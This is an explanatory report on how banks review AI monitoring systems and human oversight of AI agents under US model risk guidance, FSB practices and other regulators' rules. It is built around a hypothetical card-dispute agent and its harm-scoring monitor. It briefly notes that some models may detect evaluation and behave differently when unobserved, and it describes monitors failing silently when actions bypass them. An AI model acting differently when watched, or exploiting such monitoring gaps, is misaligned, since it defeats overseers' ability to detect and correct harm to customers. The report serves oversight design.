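# Meaningful human review of AI monitoring systems under model risk management rules

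## What is an AI monitoring system, and what does it mean to review one?

An AI monitoring system, or monitor, observes an AI system's inputs, actions or outputs and records, scores or flags them. A bank might use one on a chatbot that answers customers, or on an AI agent, which is a system that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Staff read the cases that the monitor flags, and somebody has the power to switch the AI off. Reviewing a monitor can mean examining what it has flagged or examining whether it works, and a bank can review many flagged cases while doing very little to check that the monitor works.

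AI systems still need monitoring after release, even if they were tested beforehand. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, point out that developers mostly run such tests in controlled settings. An AI system can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently when they are not. The report defines monitoring as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation, which includes far more than tools that raise alerts. It divides monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether it provides a consistent service. The other four cover human factors, security, compliance and large-scale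 effects on people. A tool that watches individual actions and flags some of them mostly does functionality monitoring. The terminology is still new, as Rao and colleagues note, and two people may well mean different things by "monitoring".

### Models and model risk

Much of the vocabulary for reviewing AI comes from the rules banks had for checking quantitative models well before they had AI agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US banking agencies issued together, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. A formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default is a model under this definition, but a spreadsheet that adds up the month's repayments is not. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

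Model risk is the potential for harm, mainly financial, from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Even an accurate model can cause harm if it is misused. For example, the default formula may be accurate for mortgages but still cost the bank money if a manager applies it to restaurant loans. Model risk management is how a firm lists, tests, approves, monitors and governs its models.

Validation assesses whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. The Federal Reserve divides it into three parts. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions (conceptual soundness), compare its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and keep checking its performance as customers, products and markets change (ongoing monitoring). For the default formula, outcomes analysis would mean comparing last year's estimates with the loans that defaulted. Validation normally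 comes before first use, though a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, under tighter limits.

In model risk management, "ongoing monitoring" means tracking whether a model still performs well. A monitor that scores an agent's actions one by one does a different job, and the bank may need ongoing monitoring of that monitor too.

Effective challenge is critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. An engineer who built the model has the expertise but isn't independent, because they are judging their own work. A validator whose objections the business routinely ignores has expertise and independence but lacks the standing to get the model changed.

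### The three lines of defence

Many financial firms divide these duties under a scheme called the three lines of defence. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, applied the scheme to AI in its consultation document *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026).

The first line of defense is the business unit that uses the AI and answers for the results. The second is a risk function outside that unit, which tracks AI risk across the firm and may independently assess a model's performance. The third is internal audit, which the Federal Reserve describes as evaluating whether the firm's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff carry out the policies. Auditors do not usually revalidate the models themselves.

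The FSB considers it essential for testers, risk managers and auditors to stay separate from the development team, but accepts that some firms will run the three lines less formally than others. Its practices remained voluntary in the final version of October 2026, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

### One action, from log to stop control

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to settle 10,000 card disputes a day. When a customer objects to a charge, the agent reads the claim and the merchant's evidence, then either refunds the money or refuses. Twenty times a day it does something harmful, such as refusing a refund the bank owes or paying out on a fraudulent claim. The bank has built oversight tooling for the agent, consisting of a monitor and control surfaces. A control surface is any point where people see or change what an AI system does,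 such as a dashboard, an approval screen or a stop control.

A customer disputes a $90 gym fee because she had cancelled her membership. Her cancellation email is in the file, but the agent never opens it and refuses the refund.

The refusal goes first into the log, a running record of what the agent did, when, and with which documents and software tools. The bank's technology team owns the log. The FSB suggests that firms record an agent's key intermediate steps as well as the final outcome. In the gym case, for example, a log entry that read only "refund refused" would not show that the email was left unopened.

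Next, the monitor reads the entry and scores how likely the action is to be harmful, from 0 to 1. Suppose the score is 0.83. The team that built the monitor owns the scoring method, and second-line validators test it.

The bank has to decide which scores need attention. It has set the threshold at 0.70, so the gym case becomes an alert. The head of card disputes is responsible for the threshold, and the risk function must agree to any change. Choosing the threshold is a business decision as much as a technical one, because a higher threshold gives staff fewer false alarms but lets more harmful actions through.

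The alert joins a queue owned by the operations manager, who decides how many analysts work on it and which cases they open first. Delay matters because a customer whose alert waits nine days may have given up by the time anyone reads it.

An analyst opens the gym case, finds the email and reverses the refusal. The analyst is responsible for that decision and records the reason. Since the agent's refusal had already taken effect, this is a human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which a person watches the system as it runs and can intervene. Under a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person would have had to approve the refusal before it took effect. A bank can use both. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. This bank, for example, might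 require approval for every dispute above $5,000.

Reversing decisions one at a time is impractical if the agent suddenly starts refusing every gym refund, so the bank also has a stop control. The duty manager in card disputes owns it, and the head of the risk function may also order its use. The control may shut the agent off at once or hand its work back to people gradually. The FSB includes gradual handover in its definition of a "kill switch".

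### A day's alerts

The monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. On an average day, it catches 16 of the 20 harmful actions and misses four. It also raises about 200 false alarms, because 9,980 of the day's actions are harmless. Analysts receive about 216 alerts, of which about 7% concern a harmful action.

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the queue requires 36 hours of work a day, or between four and five analysts working full time. Reading all 10,000 cases at the same pace would take more than 200 people. This is the practical argument for having a monitor. The FSB makes the general point that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as firms use agents more.

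Lowering the threshold would let the bank catch more harmful actions, but it would also produce more false alarms. If a lower setting caught 18 of the 20 harmful actions and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, the queue would grow to about 517 alerts. The bank would have to review 300 more alerts a day to catch two more harmful actions. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad the harmful actions are, which the bank cannot tell from the monitor's scores.

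### Alert review and monitor review

In alert review, a person examines what the monitor has flagged. The analyst with the gym case was doing this, and only had to decide whether the agent got that dispute wrong.

In monitor review, a person examines whether the monitor itself works. The reviewer needs to know whether every action reaches the monitor, whether the scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones, whether the threshold is still appropriate, whether alerts arrive, and whether the stop control works. The reviewer cannot determine these things by reading a case file.

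Someone also has to check that people are doing both alert review and monitor review. This third task needs different evidence: staffing records, the date and findings of the last monitor review, and the pattern of analysts' decisions. The FSB recommends that firms assess whether their human overseers are effective, for instance by investigating cases where people consistently approve whatever an agent recommends. At the invented bank, the operations team does alert review, the risk function leads monitor review, and internal audit checks that both happen and are done well.

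Reviewing alerts cannot replace reviewing the monitor. Even if analysts judged every alert correctly, they would learn only that 16 of the day's 216 alerts were justified. The four harmful actions that the monitor missed never entered the queue, so analysts could not tell from the queue alone whether the monitor caught 16 of 20 harmful actions or 16 of 100.

Missing traffic is just as hard to see from the analyst's chair. Suppose the bank moves the disputes that arrive through its mobile app, 3,000 a day, onto new software, and the engineers forget to connect that software to the log. The agent goes on settling those disputes, but the monitor receives no record of them. If they contain their proportional share of the harmful actions, the daily figures change like this:

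| | Monitor receives all actions | 3,000 actions bypass the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions scored | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Alerts | about 216 | about 151 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 16 | about 11 |
| Share of alerts that concern a harmful action | about 7% | about 7% |
| Harmful actions that nobody sees | 4 | about 9 |

The analysts now clear their queue by mid-afternoon. They read each alert carefully, and the same proportion turn out to be justified as before, but the number of harmful actions that go undetected has more than doubled. The only change the analysts could notice is the shorter queue, which a manager might easily take as a sign that the agent had improved. An auditor who checked only whether staff had closed their alerts on time would find no problems.

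A failure of this kind is a silent fault, in which oversight tooling stops working without raising an alarm. To find this one, somebody has to compare the number of disputes the agent settled with the number the monitor scored. The comparison takes a few minutes, but it is part of monitor review, and reviewing the alerts more thoroughly does not replace it.

### Two meanings of "supervision"

Everyone in the example so far works for the bank, and their work is supervision in one sense of the word. A firm supervises its own activity when a manager oversees staff or an analyst oversees an agent. DIGIT uses the word this way in its summary of the FSB's tenth practice, which calls for "effective human supervision" in proportion to the AI's risks, complexity and autonomy.

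Banking regulators more often use "supervision" to mean a public authority's oversight of a firm. The Federal Reserve, for example, addressed its model risk guidance to the officer in charge of supervision at each Reserve Bank, and those officers supervise banks.

Both senses apply when an authority inspects how a bank monitors its AI. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that "super intelligence" is the OCC's term for what others call artificial intelligence. The framework covers human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, performance monitoring, and internal audit, all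 of which are part of a bank's supervision of itself (OCC, 2026). It guides examiners and does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster, and examiners are to tailor their questions to the importance of each use of AI.

An OCC examiner visiting the card-dispute bank might ask for the latest monitor review and for proof that somebody had acted on it. The bank, not the examiner, is responsible for clearing alerts and finding the 3,000 missing disputes.

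## Do model risk rules cover the monitoring system itself?

For a bank in the United States, the answer depends on how the monitor works. Federal guidance on model risk covers a monitor that produces statistical estimates, but not one that applies fixed rules or uses generative AI. It does not cover AI agents either, so at the card-dispute bank it may cover the monitor but not the agent being monitored. Examiners also give the guidance less weight than they did before 2026.

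### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Reserve explained at the time that earlier publications had concentrated on validation, while SR 11-7 also covered the rest of model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) applied to every banking organisation it supervised, with allowance for size, complexity and how heavily each one used models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

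Not all banks wanted to get rid of the guidance. In a comment to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, complained that the agencies had not meaningfully updated it since 2011. But the group still called the guidance an effective foundation for managing model risk, even for banks that were adding AI to their products.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is the source of the previous section's definition of a model. The OCC published the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, so examiners lost much of the detailed material along with the main document. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the old guidance was widely viewed as too prescriptive, yet unclear in key areas.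 The new text mostly sets out principles and leaves each bank to decide how to apply them.

### What counts as a model

The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applied "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into quantitative estimates. SR 26-2 keeps most of this definition but requires the method to be "complex" and drops the reference to mathematical theories. It also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underpins the software's design or use. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input.

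The word "complex" could matter a good deal, because many monitoring tools use only a little statistics. The definition includes no test for complexity, so each bank has to decide for itself whether a moving average with an alarm is complex, and two banks could reasonably disagree.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", but says the principles still apply to other AI models. For anything excluded, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect a bank's own risk management and governance practices to guide its choice of controls. A bank therefore has no federal model risk guidance covering its agent, but this does not mean the agent needs no controls.

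The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller ones generally fall outside it, although it may still apply to a small bank that uses many complex models or does business well beyond traditional community banking. If the card-dispute bank had $80 billion in assets, it would fall within the expected range, but a $6 billion bank that bought the same agent and monitor probably would not.

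Even a large bank may have little to do for a model that the guidance covers. The effort depends on the model's materiality, which combines its exposure (how much its output matters to business decisions) with its purpose. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for changes that would make it material. A monitor that decides which of 10,000 daily payment decisions a person will see is hard to call immaterial. The agencies also regard models for managing financial risk as generally riskier than others.

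### What force the guidance has

SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism means formal findings that examiners give a bank, such as a "matter requiring attention", which is an instruction to fix a problem. According to Davis Polk, this was a deliberate break from examiners' long-standing practice of treating the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law.

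Under a footnote to the disclaimer, the agencies may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model ...". FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words the disclaimer slightly differently, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The word "alone" makes the disclaimer easier to reconcile with the footnote, because it means an examiner needs something more than a departure from the guidance.

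If the bank never validates its monitor, an examiner cannot criticise the bank merely for ignoring the validation part of SR 26-2. But if the monitor then misses thousands of wrongful refusals, the examiner may be able to act on the breach of consumer law, or argue that running the agent with an untested safeguard was unsafe, citing the failure to validate as evidence.

How much protection this provides depends on the meaning of "unsafe or unsound", which the agencies have also been changing. In October 2025, they proposed to define the term and revise the framework for matters requiring attention, according to the OCC's *2025 Bulletins* (2025). A joint final rule followed. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the OCC then revised its own policies to match, and that it may take enforcement action against a large bank for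 practices that would not prompt the same response at a community bank.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted regulators to scrap policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, because they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse. A large bank would still be unwise to ignore SR 26-2, but an examiner who finds an unvalidated monitor and no harm yet has weaker grounds for criticism than in 2025.

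### Four monitors for the same agent

The bank could watch its dispute agent in several ways, and the definition treats them differently.

The simplest monitor is a fixed threshold, such as software that flags every refund above $2,000. It estimates nothing, so it falls under the guidance's exclusion for deterministic rules. It would also miss the $90 gym refusal. A rule that flags every refusal where the agent left a customer's document unopened would catch that case, but the guidance would exclude it too, because whether a rule counts as a model doesn't depend on how well it works.

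The source of the $2,000 figure is uncertain. If a manager picked it because it seemed large, the rule isn't based on any theory. If an analyst picked it after a statistical study of past losses, the bank could hardly be certain that the design isn't based on statistical theory, even though the software would be identical in both cases.

A statistical anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags departures from it. Suppose the agent usually refuses 30% of its 10,000 daily disputes, or 3,000 a day. If the disputes are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the daily count, a measure of how much it ordinarily varies, is:

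√(10,000 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 46 refusals

A detector set at three standard deviations would raise an alarm on any day with fewer than about 2,863 refusals or more than about 3,137. The detector applies statistical theory to produce an estimate, so it is probably a model, although a bank could argue that it is too simple to be "complex".

That argument would be a mistake, because the arithmetic assumes that disputes are independent, and validators should test that assumption. It doesn't really hold, because when an airline collapses, hundreds of its customers dispute their tickets in the same week, and the daily count varies far more than the formula predicts. The detector would also miss the day's 20 harmful actions even if all of them were wrongful refusals, since they would shift the count by less than half a standard deviation.

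Engineers train a classifier on past disputes that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and it learns to score new ones. The bank's existing monitor works this way, and it gave the gym case 0.83. A classifier is the clearest of the four cases because it uses statistical methods to produce a number, is complex on any ordinary reading, and is neither generative nor agentic.

Validation also suits the monitoring system. Validators can check whether the people who labelled the training cases agreed with one another, then compare the scores with what later turned out to be harmful, including a sample of actions that scored below the 0.70 threshold. The threshold by itself is a deterministic rule, but it only has meaning in relation to the scores, so validators should assess the two together.

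A language-model judge is a generative AI system that reads the agent's log entry and the case file, then writes a verdict. It falls outside the guidance. The bank could instruct the judge to return a score from 0 to 1, and it might also give the gym case 0.83. The alert would enter the same queue and reach the same analyst, who would see no difference even though SR 26-2 no longer covered the monitor.

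| Monitor | How it finds a problem | Under SR 26-2 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Flags refunds above $2,000 | Outside | Whether statistics lay behind the choice of $2,000 |
| Statistical anomaly detector | Flags unusual daily totals | Probably inside | Whether it is "complex" |
| Trained classifier | Scores each action from labelled past cases | Inside | Few, if it is material |
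| Language-model judge | Reads each case and writes a verdict | Outside | Whether a version that returns only a score is still "generative" |

The footnote also does not settle whether a language model still counts as generative AI after engineers retrain it to output only a probability, as a classifier does. The bank should record which view it took and why.

A monitor is classified the same way whether a bank builds it or buys it from a vendor. The principles still apply even if the vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret, and the Federal Reserve lists ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis among the sound practices for vendor models. A bank that cannot see how a purchased classifier works can still test it on its own past disputes.

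The rest of the oversight tooling is mostly ordinary software. A log, a dashboard and a stop control don't estimate anything, so they aren't models. The 3,000 mobile-app disputes never reached the monitor because of a fault in the connection to the log, which is outside the classifier. A validator who tested only the records that did arrive could have approved the classifier without noticing the fault. The guidance does give validators a reason to check for missing records, since it counts input quality as part of a model's inherent risk.

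### Can a monitor and its agent sensibly have different rules?

The dispute agent is agentic AI, so SR 26-2 doesn't cover it, whichever monitor the bank chooses. If the bank chooses the classifier, SR 26-2 covers the monitor but not the agent. A monitor can also fall outside SR 26-2 when the model it checks is covered, as would happen if the bank used a language-model judge to look for odd results from its loan-default formula.

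There is a decent technical case for the split. A classifier doesn't change until engineers retrain it, and it usually gives the same score to the same case, so validators can test it once and rely on the result for a while. An agent may handle the same claim differently on two occasions, and its vendor may update the underlying model every few weeks, so an annual validation could be out of date before it is written up. Under the OCC's examiner framework, as summarized by Morrison Foerster, model risk principles may be instructive for such systems, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to how fast a system changes and how unpredictable it is.

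Harm does not depend on the type of technology. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The same reasoning applies to monitors. SR 26-2 covers a classifier that only sorts the queue and excludes the $2,000 rule, but if that rule is the only check on large refunds, a mistake in it could cost the bank more than a mistake in the classifier.

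The split also separates two systems that validators need to study together. Suppose the agent's vendor releases an update, and the agent stops ignoring customers' documents but starts misreading dates. It still makes 20 harmful decisions a day, but the classifier, which learned from the old mistakes, now catches 8 of them rather than 16. The classifier's code has not changed since it passed validation. The validators cannot explain the drop without examining the agent, which the guidance does not cover.

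SR 26-2 contains the right ideas for this situation: ongoing monitoring and the assessment of risk across models that depend on one another. When one of a pair of systems is outside the guidance, a bank only needs to apply those ideas to the pair.

A bank is more likely to stop validating its monitor by accident than on purpose. A team might replace a classifier with a language-model judge because the judge catches more harmful actions. Someone then removes the classifier from the list of models, and nobody arranges a review of the judge because no procedure calls for one. A bank that made the same switch to escape validation would gain little, because the guidance is not enforceable.

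The boundary is a poor guide to which monitors need attention, though it reasonably describes where established validation methods work well. A sensible bank would put all four monitors in one inventory, rate each by what would happen if it failed, and record separately which ones SR 26-2 covers. The judge would then get a review because the bank relies on it, whatever its technical category.

### The precedent from anti-money-laundering systems

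Banks were reviewing whether monitoring tools counted as models years before they had AI agents. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires them to look for suspicious transactions, and most large banks use software to do it. A system might flag a customer who deposits $9,500 in cash on four days in a row, just below the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions. An investigator, in much the same position as the analyst in card disputes, then reads the alert and decides whether to report the customer.

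In April 2021 the banking agencies published a joint statement on how the model risk principles related to monitoring systems. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) applied to every institution the Fed supervised that was subject to the Bank Secrecy Act. The agencies called the principles "appropriate considerations" for this work in their *Request for Information and Comment* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2021), which they issued alongside the statement. The OCC (2021) described the subject as "systems or models", which let a bank apply the principles to a tool without first deciding whether it was a model.

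The statement created no new supervisory expectations and required no particular model risk framework, according to *Agencies Issue Statement and Request Information* (2021) from the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions. It mattered in practice because of the law behind it. Mondaq's legal commentary *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* noted that the law requires these systems to be reasonably designed and based on risk. A regulator could easily decide that an automated monitor without review, testing and validation did not meet that requirement, whatever the status of the guidance.

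The commentary also describes the work, which involves periodically testing the filtering criteria and thresholds and independently validating that the system detects potentially suspicious activity. This is a form of monitor review, although its purpose is different. A bank could use nearly the same description for its dispute agent, with "harmful actions" in place of "suspicious activity".

The precedent has weaknesses. These systems watched customers, not AI, so the statement doesn't help with a monitor whose target changes every time a vendor releases an update. No statute plays quite the same role for the dispute monitor, because consumer law governs how the bank treats a disputed charge but largely lets the bank decide how to watch the agent. The agencies also rescinded the statement in April 2026, together with SR 11-7. Under the new definition, the guidance would probably not cover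 the cash-deposit rule, which is a deterministic process, but it would cover a trained classifier doing the same job.

A bank can still cite the 2021 statement as evidence that treating a monitoring tool like a model is established practice, but not as a current requirement.

### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC's framework, published on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54, covers much of what SR 26-2 leaves out. In a footnote, the OCC explains that the model risk principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to generative or agentic AI. For the dispute bank, SR 26-2 is more relevant to the classifier, and the framework is more relevant to the agent.

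The OCC calls AI "super intelligence," citing an executive order from autumn 2026. The term covers whatever federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, including a bank's customer-service chatbot, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities." This could mislead a newcomer, because in AI research "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human.

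A language-model judge seems to fall within the framework in two ways. It is a control on the agent, so examiners may consider it when they look at how the bank monitors the agent's performance. It is also a use of AI in its own right, because the OCC includes risk management among the business activities that the framework covers. An examiner could therefore ask what the judge's permitted purpose is, how the bank tested it and who is accountable for it, as with the agent. The framework's sixteen components offer many topics for such questions, including data governance, vendor risk, human oversight and recovery after a failure.

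None of this creates a duty for the bank, which does not have to measure itself against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Part of the reason is the pace of change. The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly, which would make it an awkward basis for fixed requirements. The agency also does not want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI agent wrongly refuses refunds, for example, the bank should handle that as a compliance or operational risk, using its existing processes for those risks.

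The OCC used AI to help prepare its document on human oversight of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text.

Banks will probably still read the guidance closely. Morrison Foerster notes that it offers insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank that knows the likely questions will prepare answers. SR 11-7 was also guidance, and examiners came to treat it almost as law. This time the OCC has said in advance that it does not intend that, but it is too early to tell whether examiners will follow this in practice.

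Regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations before the framework arrived, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed in June. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that state regulators supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. A state-chartered bank with the same dispute agent may therefore face a different list of questions.

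### The promised request for information

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, but the OCC wrote in April 2026 that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular. There is no sign that they had done so by early December. The OCC's November framework is not a substitute, because it comes from only one agency, is written for examiners and contains no requests to banks.

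Even a prompt request for information would not have produced new rules quickly, because it only gathers comments, and the agencies would then have to draft guidance. The comment period for the 2021 request on anti-money-laundering systems ended that June, and the OCC rescinded the bulletin containing the request five years later.

Banks have to work things out for themselves, a complaint made in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. In 2026, federal agencies placed agentic AI outside their guidance, while some state attorneys general wanted Congress to step in and move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

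### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

Other authorities have set a broader scope. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's Supervisory Statement SS1/23 defines a model much as SR 11-7 did, but allows its output to be qualitative as well as quantitative. Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its Guideline E-23. The guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in November 2025 address AI risk as a whole rather than models.

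| | What it covers | Which firms | Legal force | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Complex quantitative methods, but not generative or agentic AI | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Not enforceable by itself | Issued April 2026 |
| UK: SS1/23 | Quantitative methods, including those with qualitative outputs | Banks, building societies and major investment firms that may use internal models to calculate capital | Supervisory expectations | Published May 2023, effective May 2024 |
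| Canada: E-23 | Models, including AI and machine learning | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Supervisory expectations | Published September 2025, effective May 2027 |
| Singapore: proposed AI guidelines | AI, including generative AI and agents | All financial institutions | Guidelines rather than binding rules | Proposed November 2025 |

These texts would treat the four monitors differently. A language-model judge that writes verdicts is probably a model in the UK, where a written verdict can count as an output, and almost certainly one in Canada. Singapore's proposed guidelines would cover the judge, the classifier and the agent, so a firm would have no reason to sort them by technique. The $2,000 rule would probably fall outside those guidelines because it involves no AI. Under the UK statement, firms should consider applying the relevant parts of their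 model risk framework to deterministic methods, including simple-looking rules, if they are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions.

If an international bank used the same agent and language-model judge in New York and Toronto, neither system would fall under the US model risk guidance, but both would probably fall under the Canadian guidance from May 2027. The bank would then need to validate the judge for Toronto, and could use most of that work in New York.

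## What do regulators expect of the people who oversee AI?

Regulators want the people who oversee AI to be able to spot problems and to have the power and the incentive to act on them. Most of their published guidance on this is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight probably do not apply to the card-dispute agent. Authorities have also written far more about overseeing AI directly than about reviewing the systems that monitor it.

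### Ability, authority and incentive

The June 2026 draft of the FSB's sound practices gives the clearest test. Oversight is meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Otherwise it is nominal, or a box-ticking exercise. An analyst at the card-dispute bank could lack the ability, authority or incentive to intervene and still clear a full queue every day.

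Suppose the analyst's screen shows the agent's summary of the gym dispute, the monitor's score of 0.83, and buttons to uphold or reverse the refusal. The customer's emails are in another system that the analyst can't log in to. The summary leaves out the cancellation email because the agent never opened it. This analyst lacks the ability to check the refusal, and will probably uphold it however carefully they read the screen.

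Too little time has much the same effect. If the bank assigns only two analysts to the day's 216 alerts and each works eight hours, they have about four and a half minutes per alert instead of ten. That may be enough time to read the claim but not the evidence.

An analyst without authority might find the email and know that the refusal is wrong, but only be able to leave a note for a team leader who reads the notes on Fridays. Authority over single cases may not be enough either. If the agent starts refusing every gym refund at 2 a.m., the night analyst might notice within minutes, but have to wait for the duty manager, who arrives at 8 a.m. and is the only person who can use the stop control. At an even pace, the agent would settle another 2,500 disputes by then.

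Incentive is probably the hardest to fix. Suppose an analyst has every login and permission needed, but the bank pays a bonus for closing 60 alerts a day and requires a twenty-minute form for each reversal. About 93% of alerts are false alarms, so an analyst who always upheld the agent without reading anything would be right about 93% of the time.

The FSB suggests performance metrics that reward the quality of oversight decisions. A simple accuracy rate would not do this, because the analyst who reads nothing would score 93%. Rewarding reversals would be no better, since analysts could earn more by reversing correct decisions.

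The test resembles effective challenge, the model risk standard that requires expertise, independence and standing. Expertise roughly corresponds to ability, and standing to authority, but independence is not the same as incentive. An analyst who had no part in building the agent is independent of it, but may still have a bonus that depends on speed.

### Six forms of oversight

The FSB's draft lists six common forms of human oversight and leaves firms to choose among them according to risk, cost and what is technically possible. The card-dispute bank could use all six:

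| Form | What people do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve the AI's decisions | An analyst approves any settlement above $5,000 |
| AI-in-the-loop | Use AI to help them oversee AI | Analysts read the disputes that the monitor flags |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | An analyst takes over when the agent has low confidence |
| Human-in-command | Set the AI's limits and manage its overall impact | Senior managers bar the agent from disputes over a dead customer's card |
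| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the AI | The duty manager hands all gym disputes back to staff |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's outputs | A customer asks a person to look at her refusal again |

The bank's alert queue is a human-on-the-loop arrangement, but it is also what the FSB calls AI-in-the-loop, because the monitor is itself an AI tool. Despite the name, people are still in control, and the AI helps them watch. The FSB expects that firms may need more AI-in-the-loop oversight as they use AI for more things.

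This form of oversight depends heavily on the monitor. When the 3,000 mobile-app disputes bypassed the monitor, the bank's analysts had the ability, authority and incentive to act, but they received no alert. The draft does not try to solve the separate problem of whether one AI can reliably monitor another.

Customers can contest a decision even if the monitor did not flag it. A customer whose refund was wrongly refused already knows about the refusal, so appeals may reveal some of the four harmful actions a day that the monitor misses. But a fraudster whose false claim succeeded will not appeal, so the bank would learn almost nothing about wrongful payouts from appeals.

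The draft also recommends that firms decide in advance when to move from one form of oversight to another. The bank in the card-dispute example might let the agent settle ordinary disputes alone, but require human approval for every refusal above $200 if analysts reverse more than 12% of alerts in a week. With the rule already set, staff don't have to debate whether to tighten oversight when problems arise.

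The FSB suggests tighter controls for agents that move money. A firm may require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It may also deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction. At the card-dispute bank, this last control would involve a person in every refund and remove much of the reason for having an agent. The approval threshold is more practical. If 100 disputes a day exceeded $5,000, reading them would take about 17 hours, and the bank would need roughly two more analysts.

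Other suggestions make agents easier to track. Each agent can have its own identifier, so that the log separates its work from an analyst's. Staff can also look for signs that an agent is using more data than its task requires. If the dispute agent began opening customers' mortgage records to resolve disputes over gym fees, someone should find out why, even if its decisions were correct.

### Who should do the overseeing?

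The FSB's draft gives responsibility for monitoring AI after deployment to staff who did not help design or develop it, citing objectivity. At the card-dispute bank, the engineers who built the agent may want to show that it can settle most disputes on its own, and they could easily dismiss the gym refusal as an odd case.

The drawback is that the same engineers are the people most likely to know why the agent skips attachments, and a separate team may take weeks to work it out. The bank can get most of the benefit by having the engineers say what they think went wrong and someone else decide whether it is serious. A small firm may have only three people who understand the agent, but the draft lets smaller firms, and firms with less risky uses, adapt the practices.

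The recommendation covers people who monitor the AI. It does not address whether someone who builds a monitor may also review it, but the same argument about objectivity applies equally. A data scientist who spent months on the classifier and recommended the 0.70 threshold has an obvious reason to believe that 0.70 is right.

The FSB says firms should also record who is responsible at each stage of an AI system's life and train those people for that stage. For example, a person who approves the agent before launch needs to understand test results, while an analyst who joins a year later needs to know card-dispute rules and the agent's usual mistakes.

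If a bank buys an agent, the vendor may handle part of the oversight. The draft recommends checking before purchase how far the design allows effective human oversight and how much oversight the vendor will provide, for example when it releases a new version. An agent that gives only a final answer may be cheaper than one that records which documents it opened, but the analyst with the gym case would have much less information to review.

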